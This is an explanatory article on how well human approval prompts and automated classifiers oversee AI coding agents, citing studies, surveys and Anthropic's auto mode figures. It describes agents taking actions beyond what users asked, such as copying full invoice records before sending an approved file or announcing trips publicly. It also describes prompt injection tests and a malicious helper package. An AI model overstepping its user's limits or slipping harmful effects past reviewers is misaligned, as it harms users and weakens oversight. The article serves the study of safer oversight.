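Hidden effects are easier to fix. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs each command in a disposable copy, as Tether does, but with the network off. Another model then receives a short report of what the command changed, which secrets it read and what it tried to contact. If that model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

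The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that damaged files, each paired with a task in which the tool was safe. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Caper in its place, 6.9% did, and Caper blocked the command in only 2.0% of the safe tasks. Both setups used the same GPT model to make the decisions, so the comparison isolates the benefit of observing the effects first but doesn't measure the classifier that Anthropic normally uses.

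A human approver could use the same kind of report, since "Deletes the source code" is far easier to judge than `make clean && make`. However, the approvers in the tests were all models.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a reply to Anthropic's article of the same title, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. The test repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks optimised against an older Claude model. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any classifier could catch a malicious helper package that a project's own instructions tell the agent to run.

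### Conditions in which people catch more

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering emails and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of them.

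Several things could explain the gap between 59.6% and Anthropic's 13.6%. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or money involved. Participants answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so they had reason to stay alert. Their choices also depended heavily on the action. About 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% let it announce the trip publicly.

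A second group could set a rule in advance for each of four types of action, choosing to allow it, refuse it or be asked about it. They chose to be asked in 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked 97 of 245 unwanted actions, about 40%. Letting people write their own rules doesn't help much if they use the rules to postpone decisions.

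*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the contents of an approval prompt matter. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies full invoice records into `report.csv` and then asks to send it to the auditor. As with the copied inventory in Tether's example, the problem is visible only in the earlier copying step.

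They gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
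| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, which only reorganised it, may have made no difference, since the adjusted estimate ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Better prompts also took about twice as long to review. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour, so an owner has time for this kind of review only for a small number of decisions.

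The best prompt also depends on a monitor that tracks where a file's contents came from. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of the violations. Reviewers would receive no useful warning about the other 10.8%.

### What developers say they do

Surveys suggest that many developers don't review coding agents' actions as closely as the code the agents write. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, so careful code review made little difference. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review.

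Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines that have changed, were less likely to carelessly approve actions such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. These developers may have been more cautious to begin with, but a diff also gives a reviewer something concrete to check.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully. One third said they skimmed them, and one third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so they don't measure how often people catch bad actions, and people probably pay less attention than they report.

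The pattern is older than coding agents. Studies cited by Salerno and colleagues found that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and that people noticed security warnings less when they were repeated. Research on automation has found that people monitor a system less closely when they are busy with something else, as a developer running several agents usually is. In code review, the main difficulty is understanding the change, and more prompts won't help with that. In the survey of 203 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce.

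### What approval is for

Anthropic argues that automated checks should replace routine approval because, realistically, users would otherwise click through prompts or turn them off. As evidence, it cites real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval when the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who does this for production systems. Manual sessions may therefore contain more harm partly because they involve riskier work.

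Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, agrees that approving each action can't be the main protection, but recommends fixed limits on what agents can reach in addition to classifiers. It also describes research by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Interrupting the agent is a form of oversight, provided that someone is watching and the damage can still be undone.

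Others would keep people for a few decisions that are consequential and easy to read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited budget, so a system that asks more often can be less safe. Anthropic's figures make the point concrete. Suppose a filter is so poor that it sends a person only 40 of every 100 dangerous commands, but also so few harmless ones that the person stays as alert as testers were early in a session:

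```
everything goes to the person:   100 × 0.05  =  5 caught
only 40 reach the person:         40 × 0.17  =  6.8 caught
```

The poor filter still does slightly better, but seven in 100 is a terrible result. Fewer prompts help only if they are also much easier to judge.

According to Vorwerck, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, built a prototype of this kind that sent each action to a small model. The model approved the routine 90%, and the sensitive actions went to a person through Slack. Zhou shelved the prototype when Anthropic released auto mode, but still reviews by hand what the agent writes about colleagues' code before it goes out.

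The division of work at Nuro was sensible, but nobody has published how many bad actions the people on Slack caught. Sending them ten per cent of actions may also be too much. If an agent took 200 actions in a session, a person would receive 20 requests. Zhou often runs three or four sessions at once, which would mean 60 to 80 requests, past the point where Anthropic's testers did worst.

Approval can also establish who is accountable. The engineer at Gusto says, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Someone has to answer for a production release or a payment, and a person who must put their name to it may take more care. An investigator can also use the record to find out whom to ask. But a name on an approval doesn't show that the person could have recognised the danger. If the prompt showed only `make reload`, it would be unfair to blame the administrator for what the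 Makefile did.

The evidence favours automated checks for routine commands and human review for a few important decisions, with reviewers given enough information to judge them. A company may still require a signature for accountability, but shouldn't count the signature as a safeguard until someone has measured what the signers catch.

An owner can measure this much as Anthropic's vendor did. If the web shop's agent stores its proposed repairs for the morning, a colleague could occasionally add a bad one that the software would never carry out, and record whether the administrator rejects it. The result would be rough. An administrator whose true catch rate was only 74% would still have about a 5% chance of catching ten out of ten:

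```
0.74^10  ≈  0.05
```
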